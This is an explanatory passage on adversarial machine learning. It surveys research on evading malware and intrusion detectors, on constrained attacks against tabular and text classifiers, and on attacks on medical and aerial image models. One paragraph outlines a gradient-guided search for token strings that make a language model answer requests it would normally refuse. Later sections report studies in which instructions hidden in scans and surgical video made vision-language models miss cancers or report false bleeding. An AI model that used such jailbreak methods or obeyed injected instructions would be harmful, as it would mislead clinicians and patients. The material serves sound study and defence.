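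Liveness checks also suit only systems meant for live speakers. An audio language model that summarises podcasts or processes the sound in videos has to accept recordings.

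## What replaces small perturbations in programs, network traffic, tables and text?

In programs, network traffic, tables and text, attackers replace the small perturbation with a change that keeps the object valid and working, such as extra code in a program, a longer repayment period in a loan record or a synonym in a sentence. The change may be numerically large. A photograph remains valid after every pixel shifts by a few brightness levels, as does a recording after someone adds faint noise, but a program with one altered byte may not run, and a loan record with one altered field may contradict itself.

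These attacks are digital, so printing or playback doesn't weaken them. But the attacker usually can't directly edit the model's numerical inputs. A malware scanner, for example, receives a file and computes those numbers itself.

### From a real object to a list of numbers

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2020) distinguishes the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, documents and network connections, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a model computes on. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z).

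An attacker who has the model's gradients can find a useful perturbation δ to the original features x, just as for an image. The attacker then needs a real object whose features are x + δ. With an image file this is easy, because the attacker can set each pixel separately. With a program, there is usually no formula for getting from the features back to the code, and a program with those features may not exist. Suppose one feature is 1 if an app asks for permission to use the camera and 0 if it doesn't. A gradient attack with a budget of 0.03 might raise the feature from 0 to 0.03, a value that no real app can have.

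The framework therefore describes an attack as a sequence T of changes to the object itself, which must meet four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A change that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make the change to a real object | Setting a yes-or-no feature to 0.03 |
| Preserved function | The object still does what the attacker needs | Removing the code that does the harm |
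| Plausibility | The object looks genuine on inspection | Adding calls whose results nothing uses |
| Resistance to preprocessing | The change survives automatic cleaning | Adding redundant bytes that a scanner strips out |

Preprocessing has the same role here as compression and resizing have for images. It can also remove accidental clues that a model has learned. After one attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, the researchers found that the presence of fonts had strongly influenced the classification. Such a clue is easy for an attacker to exploit and for a defender to remove.

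Even a permitted change rarely affects only the intended feature. A new call to a system function needs valid parameters and supporting code, which bring features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, η:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags any total above zero. A malicious app scores 2, and the attacker adds a harmless-looking feature with a weight of −3, expecting a score of −1. If the code that carries this feature also adds another feature with a weight of +1.5, the total is 0.5 and the detector still flags the app. Such side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can also help the attacker by lowering the score.

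Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real object can exist only if there is a feature-space attack that obeys the problem's constraints on features. Such a feature-space attack guarantees a real one when the attacker can change every feature at will, as in an image file. For programs, an attack shown to work only on feature values is therefore weak evidence of a threat.

### Android malware

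Pierazzi and colleagues tested the framework on DREBIN, a detector that examines an Android app's code without running it. DREBIN records yes-or-no features, such as permissions and web addresses, and gives each one a weight. The researchers also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly so an attacker has to change more features.

The experiments used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. The attacker had full knowledge of both detectors. The attack only added material from harmless apps, in a form meant to leave the malware's behaviour unchanged. It also limited suspicious additions, such as new permissions. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the attack, one that barely crossed the detector's threshold and one that went well past it.

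| Measure | DREBIN | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Test malware detected before the attack | 5,330 of 5,952 (90%) | 4,108 of 5,952 (69%) |
| Detected malware that the researchers' tool could modify without an error | 85.0–89.5% | 73.3–80.4% |
| Modified malware that evaded the detector | 100% | 100% |

The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the tool failed. If those count as failures, the attack succeeded on 73% to 90% of the detected malware. The researchers attribute these failures to bugs in the software they built on, which a determined attacker might fix. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

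Sec-SVM, a hardened malware detector, forced the attack to add more features, but this gave little protection. Transplanted code can bring in several features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Sec-SVM also missed 31% of the malware before any attack, compared with 10% for the ordinary detector.

The researchers checked that modified apps installed and started on a simulated phone, but they didn't test every function. We can also infer little from their result about scanners that watch an app while it runs. In an extended version of the study, which used about 150,000 apps, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) again evaded both detectors.

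### What a sender controls in network traffic

An intrusion detector often reads a summary of each connection, with fields for its length, size and type. The sender controls some of these fields better than others:

| Field | What the sender can do |
|---|---|
| Bytes sent | Add padding, but not send less than the attack needs |
| Time between packets | Wait longer, but not send faster than the network allows |
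| Protocol and service | Choose only combinations that work together |
| Bytes received and state of the connection | Influence them, but the other computer also has a say |
| Averages and totals | Change them only by changing the fields behind them |

Attacks on tabular data can be tightly restricted. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) includes a dataset of traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The attacker may change 432 of the 756 features that describe the traffic, subject to 360 rules. One rule prevents the attacker from reducing the number of connections, and another caps packets at 1,500 bytes.

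Attack methods made for images often break the rules that network data must follow. For example, a table of network traffic typically stores the protocol in three columns, one each for TCP, UDP and ICMP, with a 1 in the correct column and a 0 in the others. Projected gradient descent (PGD), if allowed to change each value by up to 0.03, can turn 1, 0, 0 into 0.97, 0.03, 0, which cannot describe a real connection.

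Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often this happens. They ran seven standard attacks on a neural network that detects malicious traffic. They then rounded the yes-or-no fields and discarded every record that still broke the rules. For the worst attack, 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid. They also tried the examples on other detectors and gave each attack a severity score, which is higher when the attack does more damage:

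| Target | PGD, all examples | PGD, valid only | JSMA, all examples | JSMA, valid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.80 | 1.70 | 36.32 | 25.55 |
| Random forest | 48.03 | 4.27 | 41.61 | 4.27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 38.42 | 0.85 | 35.39 | 44.13 |
| Convolutional network | 54.38 | 0.16 | 23.83 | 9.98 |

PGD changes every field, so it breaks many rules. JSMA changes only a few fields and usually kept more of its effect. Some scores for valid examples are identical across attacks, possibly because few examples were valid, so small differences deserve little weight.

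Like the researchers in the ballot studies, Grini and colleagues tested unadapted attacks and discarded invalid examples only after each attack had finished. An attacker who kept the examples valid from the start might do much better.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, provide evidence that this can happen. They attacked CatBoost, a widely used model built from decision trees, which had learned to classify network traffic with 99.74% accuracy. Two of their attacks came from image research and needed only the model's answers. A third, A2PM, was designed to respect the structure of a table. The table gives the share of 1,000 records whose classification changed:

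| Attack | Rules ignored | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| A2PM | – | 89.2% |

Without rules for valid data, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. Enforcing the rules on its finished examples roughly halved its success. A2PM outperformed the unrestricted attack even with the rules in place, and took 0.17 seconds, compared with more than three minutes for HopSkipJump. In a separate test, A2PM made 84.5% of malicious records pass as normal traffic.

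A tester could therefore exaggerate what HopSkipJump can do by counting invalid records, or make the detector look safe by discounting them without trying a better attack. Silva and colleagues' tool rates robustness from 0 to 100 and discounts unrealistic examples. With attacks that ignored the rules, CatBoost's worst-case score was 73, which the tool labels "robust", compared with 13 for attacks that followed them.

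Even the 89.2% doesn't show that anyone could send this traffic. The model used only four fields, and one of them, the state of the connection, depends partly on the other computer. The rules mainly checked that each field held an allowed value. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) separates three questions that are easily confused in such tests: whether a record obeys explicit rules, whether it resembles real data, and whether real traffic could produce it. A record can obey the rules even if it doesn't resemble real data and real traffic couldn't produce it.

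### A loan with no interest

The fields of a table often depend on one another. For example, a loan of 12,000 with no interest, repaid over 24 months, has a monthly payment of 12,000 / 24 = 500. An attacker finds that the lender's model would approve the loan if the payment were 480.

| Record | Loan | Months | Payment | Total repaid | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12,000 | 24 | 500 | 12,000 | Yes |
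| Only the payment changes | 12,000 | 24 | 480 | 11,520 | No |
| The term changes too | 12,000 | 25 | 480 | 12,000 | Yes |
| The loan changes too | 11,520 | 24 | 480 | 11,520 | Yes |

The second record is closest to the original, but it describes an impossible loan. The third is valid, but lowering the payment also lengthens the term, which may affect the model's risk score. If the lower payment reduces the score by 2 points and the extra month raises it by 0.5, the attacker gains only 1.5. The fourth record is also valid, but the applicant borrows 480 less, which may not be what the applicant wants.

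The rules can also make small changes impossible. If the lender offers only 24-month and 36-month loans, the nearest available payment below 500 is about 333.

One way for an attack to handle a rule is to add a penalty to its objective. Here the payment should equal the loan divided by the number of months, and the penalty is the gap between those two values, which is 20 for the second record and 0 for the other three. Another way is to repair each candidate by choosing the loan and the number of months freely, then recalculating the payment. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recalculates dependent traffic features in this way.

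Penalizing rule violations doesn't always remove all of them. On real loan data, *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) produced examples that fooled a network about as well as those from earlier constrained attacks but came much closer to satisfying the rules.

Attacks on tables also require someone to know the rules that records must follow. According to the literature review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), researchers in 14 studies wrote these rules by hand from knowledge of the domain. If a rule is missing, the attack may produce impossible records, and if the rules are too strict, it may miss possible ones. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) proposes learning the rules from data, but a pattern in past records is not necessarily a rule. If every past borrower chose a 24- or 36-month loan,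 the data can't show whether the lender would refuse a 25-month one.

### How much do valid attacks achieve on tables?

Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural networks designed for tabular data on five tasks. They attacked only records that matter to an attacker or to safety, such as phishing addresses that the model had correctly flagged. They counted an attack as a failure if it produced an invalid record.

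*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes a two-stage attack on tabular data called CAA. The first stage is a version of PGD that turns each rule the data must satisfy into a penalty and repairs the record after every step. The second is a slower genetic search that mutates and combines records and keeps the most promising.

The table shows the percentage of these records that each model classified correctly before and under attack, after ordinary training:

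| Records | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected loans | 69.5 → 7.9 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 67.4 → 0.4 |
| Phishing addresses | 93.6 → 8.9 | 94.4 → 10.8 | 92.5 → 49.5 | 93.3 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 11.0 |
| Intensive-care patients who died | 75.5 → 45.9 | 77.5 → 60.9 | 72.3 → 50.3 | 77.7 → 50.3 | 79.8 → 5.3 |
| Botnet traffic | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.8 → 94.1 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 96.0 → 0.0 |
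| Windows malware | 95.0 → 94.0 | 95.0 → 94.0 | 95.0 → 95.0 | 93.0 → 93.0 | 99.0 → 97.0 |

Limiting an attack to changes that follow the data's rules doesn't by itself make a model safe. On the loan data, the attack followed every rule and didn't change 19 features set by the lender, yet four of the five models had a robust accuracy below 8%. All five had similar ordinary accuracy before the attack, so those scores didn't show which models were vulnerable.

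*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) varied the length of the attack's gradient stage from 5 to 100 steps, and STG's robust accuracy on phishing addresses stayed at 58.0% throughout. Stopping that stage too early therefore doesn't explain STG's better results on loans and phishing.

The malware row seems to contradict the Android study, in which every modified app evaded detection. The tests differ in operating system, features and models, but the limit on the size of the change may matter most. Simonetto and colleagues set it at an l2 distance of 0.5. Switching a single yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, so this limit would have ruled out every addition in the Android attack. Malware authors have no reason to respect such a limit, so the high scores are weak evidence that these detectors would withstand their attacks.

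The benchmark also compared attacks that followed the rules with attacks that ignored them. Among models with ordinary training, robustness against one kind was unrelated to robustness against the other. A company that chose its model by testing with image-style attacks, which ignore the rules, could easily pick one that is weak against attacks that follow them.

### Why text has no tiny steps

A text model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each. An attacker can compute the gradient for an embedding, but changing the embedding slightly usually gives a vector that matches no token, so no text would produce it. The attacker has to replace, add or remove at least one whole character or word instead, and any reader who compares the two versions can see the change.

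Attackers therefore search among substitutions. A typical word-substitution attack works as follows:

1. Remove each word in turn and measure how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls.
2. Start with the word that matters most and list possible synonyms.
3. Discard any synonym that changes the meaning of the sentence too much, according to an automatic measure.
4. Keep the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most.
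5. Move on to the next word until the label changes or no words remain.

TextFooler, a well-known attack from 2019, uses this kind of greedy search. It needs only the model's scores, so it works in the black-box setting. The automatic measure usually compares embeddings by cosine similarity, as face recognition does.

With white-box access, the gradient can rank every possible replacement at once. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current token's embedding, then

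estimated rise in loss = (e_new − e_old) · g

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement. Take embeddings of only two numbers, with e_old = (0.5, 0.5) and g = (2, −1):

| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from the current token | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.7, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 |
| B | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 |
| C | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 |

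Candidate C looks best according to the gradient, but the gradient is accurate only for small steps, and replacing a token is a large one. The attacker therefore runs the model on the most promising candidates, keeps the one that works best, and repeats the search from there.

The same method can look for a string of tokens that makes a language model more likely to answer a request it would normally refuse. The attacker writes the whole prompt, so there is no original wording to preserve and the string can be gibberish. That makes the search easier, but a filter that flags improbable text may catch the string. The string also has to still work after preprocessing, because the search selects tokens but the attacker sends text, which the model's software may split into different tokens.

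### What people make of altered text

A synonym attack counts as a success only if the new text keeps the original meaning, because otherwise the model may be right to change its answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) checked whether two leading attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, met this condition.

Some adversarial examples kept the opinion of the original movie review. One review told readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" made the classifier label it positive. Other attacks changed the opinion itself, so a classifier that labels the altered review negative has made no obvious mistake. For example, the attack replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in one review and turned a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike".

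In one study, people rated whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the study's threshold of 4. A grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. When people saw a mixture of real sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler, they correctly told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

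Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the required similarity between words and between sentences until people generally agreed that the meaning was the same, and they rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The target was BERT, a language model from 2018, trained separately for each task:

| Task | Success of original attack | Success of stricter attack | Meaning preserved, original | Meaning preserved, stricter |
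|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Logical relation between sentences (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| Logical relation between sentences (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

Most of the drop in attack success comes from the requirement to preserve meaning. On the IMDB reviews, removing the grammar check from the stricter attack raised its success rate only from 13.9% to 15.0%, but removing the limit on word similarity raised it to 87.1%. People also found the stricter attack's examples harder to spot, identifying them correctly 58.8% of the time.

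Morris and colleagues also found that TextFooler's higher reported success than GeneticAttack came from looser rules, not from a better search. When they gave both searches the same rules, GeneticAttack's did slightly better.

In network traffic, an attack designed around the rules recovered most of the lost success, but a better search helped synonym attacks on text only slightly. Under the strict rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 12.0% of the time on single-sentence reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's, and it needed about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27.

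The low success rates apply to synonym swaps, and Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would fare against paraphrases that rewrite whole sentences. Language models have since become far better at paraphrasing, so an attacker today may find valid changes that a list of synonyms doesn't contain. An automatic threshold can also reject harmless changes, not just harmful ones. A success rate of 5% to 15% is enough for an attacker who can try many texts and needs only one to work.

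Not every attacker has to satisfy all these conditions. A spammer can misspell a word if readers will still recognise it, but a student trying to evade a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Human ratings of "suspicion" matter only when a person will read the text and has a reason to object.

### Can defenders use the same rules?

A defender can also check inputs against the rules. A lender that receives the impossible loan record can reject it or replace the stated payment with one it calculates itself. Simonetto and colleagues describe systems that quarantine any input that breaks a rule. For text, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that a grammar checker can easily detect ungrammatical adversarial examples.

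These checks differ in how often they flag honest users. A genuine interest-free loan always satisfies the payment rule, so enforcing it causes no false alarms. Genuine reviews and emails often contain grammatical errors, so a filter that rejected every error would block many of them. Both checks stop only attackers who break the rule, so they would not stop the 25-month loan.

A stronger defence builds the attacker's limits into the model. The Android attack added harmless material to malware, which fails against a monotonic classifier because adding a feature can never lower the suspicion score. However, Pierazzi and colleagues cite a 2018 test on Windows malware in which monotonic classifiers had many false alarms and detected 13% less malware on average. They also suggest, but did not test, that an attacker might get round the defence by starting with a harmless app and adding only a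 small malicious part, so that the score stays low.

Defenders can also train on valid adversarial examples. In TabularBench, this raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy on rejected loans from 7.9% to 70.3% and RLN's from zero to 63.0%, but VIME's only from 2.4% to 10.4%. For text, Morris and colleagues found no significant change in robustness when they added adversarial examples to BERT's training data, whether 825 from the stricter attack or 7,382 from the original one.

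A model can also have high robust accuracy after such training and still be useless. TabNet's robust accuracy on phishing addresses rose from 11.0% to 91.8%, the highest of the five. But its accuracy on ordinary data, which included both phishing and legitimate addresses, fell from 94.6% to 70.0%. Of the addresses it flagged, 37% were legitimate, up from about 5%. Because the benchmark attacks only phishing addresses, a model that flagged every address would have had perfect robust accuracy.

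## Are medical scans and aerial images easier to attack than ordinary photographs?

An attacker who can edit the image file probably needs a smaller change to fool a medical model than a model trained on everyday photographs, although the best-known comparison exaggerates the gap. Attacks on aerial image files also work well, but the tests did not compare them with attacks on ordinary photographs. Physical attacks are harder in both domains than on ordinary photographs. A printed patch takes up very few pixels when seen from the air, and physical attacks on medical scans remain mostly hypothetical.

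Hospitals take medical scans from set positions at set exposures, so an attack doesn't have to survive the changes in angle or light found in everyday photographs. Aerial images differ from everyday photographs in the opposite way, because they are taken from above through changing light and weather, and the objects in them may be only a few pixels wide.

### Who would alter a scan?

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argue that people have a financial motive to attack medical models. They cite an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. If an insurer pays for surgery only after a model confirms the diagnosis, a dishonest clinic could profit by altering the image to get that confirmation. An insurer could alter images to make mild eye disease look healthy, and a drug company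 could alter the scans in a clinical trial. In each of these hypothetical cases, the attacker already handles the file and doesn't need to break in.

A clinic could also submit another patient's scan, but an insurer could check for this by comparing each image with the patient's earlier ones, since retinas, chest X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Faint noise leaves those identifying features in place, so an altered image could still pass the check. An attacker can also choose borderline cases, on which specialists disagree, so that a human reviewer can't be sure the model is wrong.

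To test the threat, the researchers trained models to find diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. The table gives each model's accuracy:

| Image | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, made on a surrogate | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, made on a surrogate | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real image of the wrong class | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

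The surrogates had the same architecture as their targets, which favours the attacker. The researchers also added the patches with software. They suggest that an eye doctor could stick one to the camera lens, but they did not test this. A pattern that close to a lens would normally be badly out of focus.

### Easier to fool

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) found that a white-box PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 1/255 reduced accuracy on the same three tasks to between 0% and 0.43%. They say attacks on ordinary photographs often require a budget of more than 8/255.

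The true gap is probably smaller than eightfold, because the attacks on photographs had a harder task. They were targeted, so they had to produce one chosen label out of many, while the medical attacks only had to flip a choice between two diagnoses. In the small printing experiment described earlier, a classifier failed to recognise any of six ordinary photographs, supplied as digital files, after an untargeted attack at 4/255.

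Adding diagnoses made the attack easier, so having only two possible answers does not explain the weakness. At a perturbation size of 0.3/255, the one-step attack reduced a chest model's accuracy to 16.3% with two possible diagnoses, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that some medical images are full of biological texture, which gives the attacker large areas where small changes affect the output. They give more importance to the second, that developers use big networks built for everyday photographs on much simpler medical tasks, which makes the loss rise steeply around each image. They support this with plots for example images, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with smaller networks would be. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (2026), a study of malaria microscopy,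 cites another suggestion, that foreground and background overlap in medical images.

### Easier to detect

The same attacks were also easy to detect. Ma and colleagues trained detectors on the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its answer. One detector, which measured how close an image's features lie to those of normal training images, had an AUC above 0.99 against all four attacks on all three tasks. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On ordinary photographs, such detectors often have an AUC below 0.8 against some attacks.

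According to the researchers, a medical network normally responds to a small region around the disease. The perturbation covers the whole image and draws the network's attention to irrelevant areas, so the features of an attacked scan stand out. In an ordinary photograph, a large area already influences the network, so the same disturbance is less conspicuous.

These attackers were not trying to avoid detection. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attack confined to the diseased region might fool both the model and the detector. Their detectors scored a perfect 1.00 on types of attack they had not been trained on, but that test reused the images from training.

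A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 99% of altered scans and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If one scan in 10,000 is altered, the detector raises about 100 false alarms for every attack it catches.

Finlayson and colleagues propose that the scanner store a hash, a short code computed from the image, as soon as it takes the picture. If someone later edits the file, it will no longer match the stored code, so the check doesn't depend on recognising the attack. This would expose added noise but not a patch that was in front of the lens.

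### Shared starting points

An outsider usually has to attack through a surrogate. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, studied how much the surrogate's training matters. Medical developers often take a network already trained on ImageNet (a "pretrained" network) and adjust it on scans, so two developers who do this start from similar networks.

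The attack budget was about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives the target model's AUC, which here measures how well it ranks diseased images above healthy ones. A score below 0.5 means the model more often ranks the healthy image above the diseased one.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
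| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target without pretraining, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Neither pretrained, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Neither pretrained, different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Shared pretraining made attacks on retinal and chest images transfer much better between models, even models with different architectures. For lymph-node tissue, where pretraining did not improve ordinary accuracy, it made attacks transfer less well.

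Giving up pretraining would make the retinal model somewhat less accurate. But the danger comes mainly from the similarity between the target and the surrogate, the model used to craft the attack. When the two shared an architecture but only the target was pretrained, the attack lowered the retinal AUC from 0.94 to 0.80 instead of to zero. Attacks between models of the same architecture were also weaker when the surrogate was trained on different patients from the target.

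Bortsova and colleagues advise developers not to rely only on standard networks and public data, and to keep design details private. This may be hard to do, since Finlayson and colleagues expect peer review and regulatory approval to make most architectures public.

### Does the architecture matter?

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared two architectures on slides of kidney cancer. ResNet, a convolutional network, builds up its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and can relate distant squares directly. The table gives each model's AUC for identifying the cancer's subtype under PGD:

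| Model | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

With ordinary training, the transformer was far more robust than ResNet. After adversarial training, ResNet did slightly better at every attack budget, though both models were tested on the same kind of attack they had been trained on.

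The budgets in the table are extremely small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, even the largest is less than half of one level in an ordinary image file, so saving the file would round the change away. At a much larger budget of 0.1, PGD changed the answer on 64.0% of image tiles for ResNet and 60.9% for the transformer, so the transformer's advantage had almost disappeared. A doctor viewing altered tiles began to notice the noise only at about 0.13 for the transformer and 0.19 for ResNet. That estimate comes from one observer and three tiles, but it suggests that an attacker could make much larger changes than those in the table without being noticed.

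The newer *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) computed a single noise pattern that works on many images. Its budget was 20, apparently out of 255, which is about 50 times the largest in the table. The targets were seven foundation models, large networks that supply features for many pathology tasks. Most such models are transformers. On nine types of tissue, accuracy with UNI2-h, the model used to make the pattern, fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to guessing. It also fell from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath, neither of which the attacker had used to make the pattern.

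Because the pattern is fixed, the attacker doesn't need to see a patient's slide in advance. Blurring the image removed most of the pattern's effect, but also detail that pathologists need. When Wang and colleagues included the blur in the optimisation, the new pattern worked despite the blurring.

### Instructions written into the image

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. Because they can read text inside a scan, they are vulnerable to the prompt injection described earlier for audio.

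Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this with 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, tissue slides and skin photographs. They told each model to describe the organ as healthy. The instruction appeared in the accompanying text, in the image or in the image before it, and some versions were tiny or nearly the same colour as the background. The table gives the share of answers that missed the cancer:

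| Model | No injected instruction | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attacker needs no gradient, surrogate or access to the model. Hiding the injected words made little difference for GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low-contrast text reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate from 58% to 33%. Asking the models to behave ethically reduced successful injections only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 64.8% to 27.8%.

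*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by putting misleading text into 100 clips of surgical video. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant, answered 80% of questions correctly without an attack, 71% when the text appeared briefly at the start and 50% when it stayed throughout. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 65%, 44% and 24%.

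False text could also make a model report an emergency that didn't exist. On ten clips without bleeding, a caption reporting bleeding cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 3%. Text disguised as device information was as effective as an obvious caption against o4-mini-high, but less so against the other three models. Newer models have replaced all those tested in both studies, so these rates illustrate a type of weakness but don't measure the risk from current products.

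### How many pixels does a car cover?

In an aerial image, the number of pixels an object covers is roughly

area of the object / g²

where g is the width of ground that one pixel records. Doubling the camera's height doubles g and leaves a quarter of the pixels. The table applies this to a car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 metres with a one-square-metre patch on its roof:

| Ground width of one pixel | Pixels on the car | Pixels on the patch |
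|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 9,000 | 1,111 |
| 10 cm | 810 | 100 |
| 30 cm | 90 | 11 |
| 1 m | 8 | 1 |

An attacker might design the patch with 32,000 separately coloured points. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the camera blends nearly 3,000 of them into each pixel, leaving only about 11 blocks of colour. The detector also gets less information about the car, which may make it easier to confuse. In the simulated decal study described earlier, the loss of detail weakened the attack more than it weakened the detector, and the patch rarely worked from above 50 metres.

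### Patches on and around real cars

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first physical tests of attacks on aerial object detection. They had full access to the detector, a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead images. They printed two alternatives, a one-square-metre patch for a car's roof and a set of three strips to lay on the ground around the car. A driver can park among the strips without altering the car.

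They filmed a side street from a building 40 metres up and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The table gives the detector's average confidence in each parked car as a share of its confidence without the patch, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Car, patch and light | Side street | Car park |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, roof, sun | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| White, roof, sun | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grey, roof, shade | 0.26 | – |
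| White, roof, shade | 0.20 | – |
| Blue, roof, shade | – | 0.21 |
| Grey, strips, sun | 0.43 | – |
| White, strips, sun | 0.75 | – |

An unpatched car typically scored about 0.9, and the detector reported anything that scored above 0.5. A ratio of 0.75 therefore gives an average score of about 0.68, so the detector usually still reported the car.

The better placement differed between edited images and the real street. In edited images of the side street, the strips lowered confidence by 81% and the roof patch by 71%. On the real street, the roof patch worked better, possibly because the strips were only 20 centimetres wide and so had less width to lose to blur.

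Shade helped the attack on the white car but made no difference to the grey one. Roof patches worked less well on both cars in the car park, even though the version made for the car park had been the stronger one in edited images. The height, camera and surroundings changed together, so the cause can't be isolated from this test.

Part of the effect may come simply from covering the roof. In edited images, patches of random colours lowered confidence by 22% to 51%, but Du and colleagues did not print a random patch for comparison.

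### Weather, satellites and radar

Du and colleagues tested weather only in simulation. On the side street, the roof patch lowered confidence by 71%, but this fell to 62% with added snow, rain, fog and changes in brightness and season. A patch optimised with these conditions included did worse, lowering confidence by 56% in the same test.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) also concludes that optimising for weather doesn't help, but its results depend on the measure. In clear images, the roof patch optimised for weather lowered the detector's confidence less than the ordinary patch did (54% against 73%). But it reduced average precision further (to 4.1% against 6.0%), and average precision is the better guide to whether the detector still finds cars. Simulated weather alone cut average precision from 56.2% to 34.2%, so bad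 weather can hide some cars without any patch. The paper's physical results repeat those of Du and colleagues, so they are not a second test.

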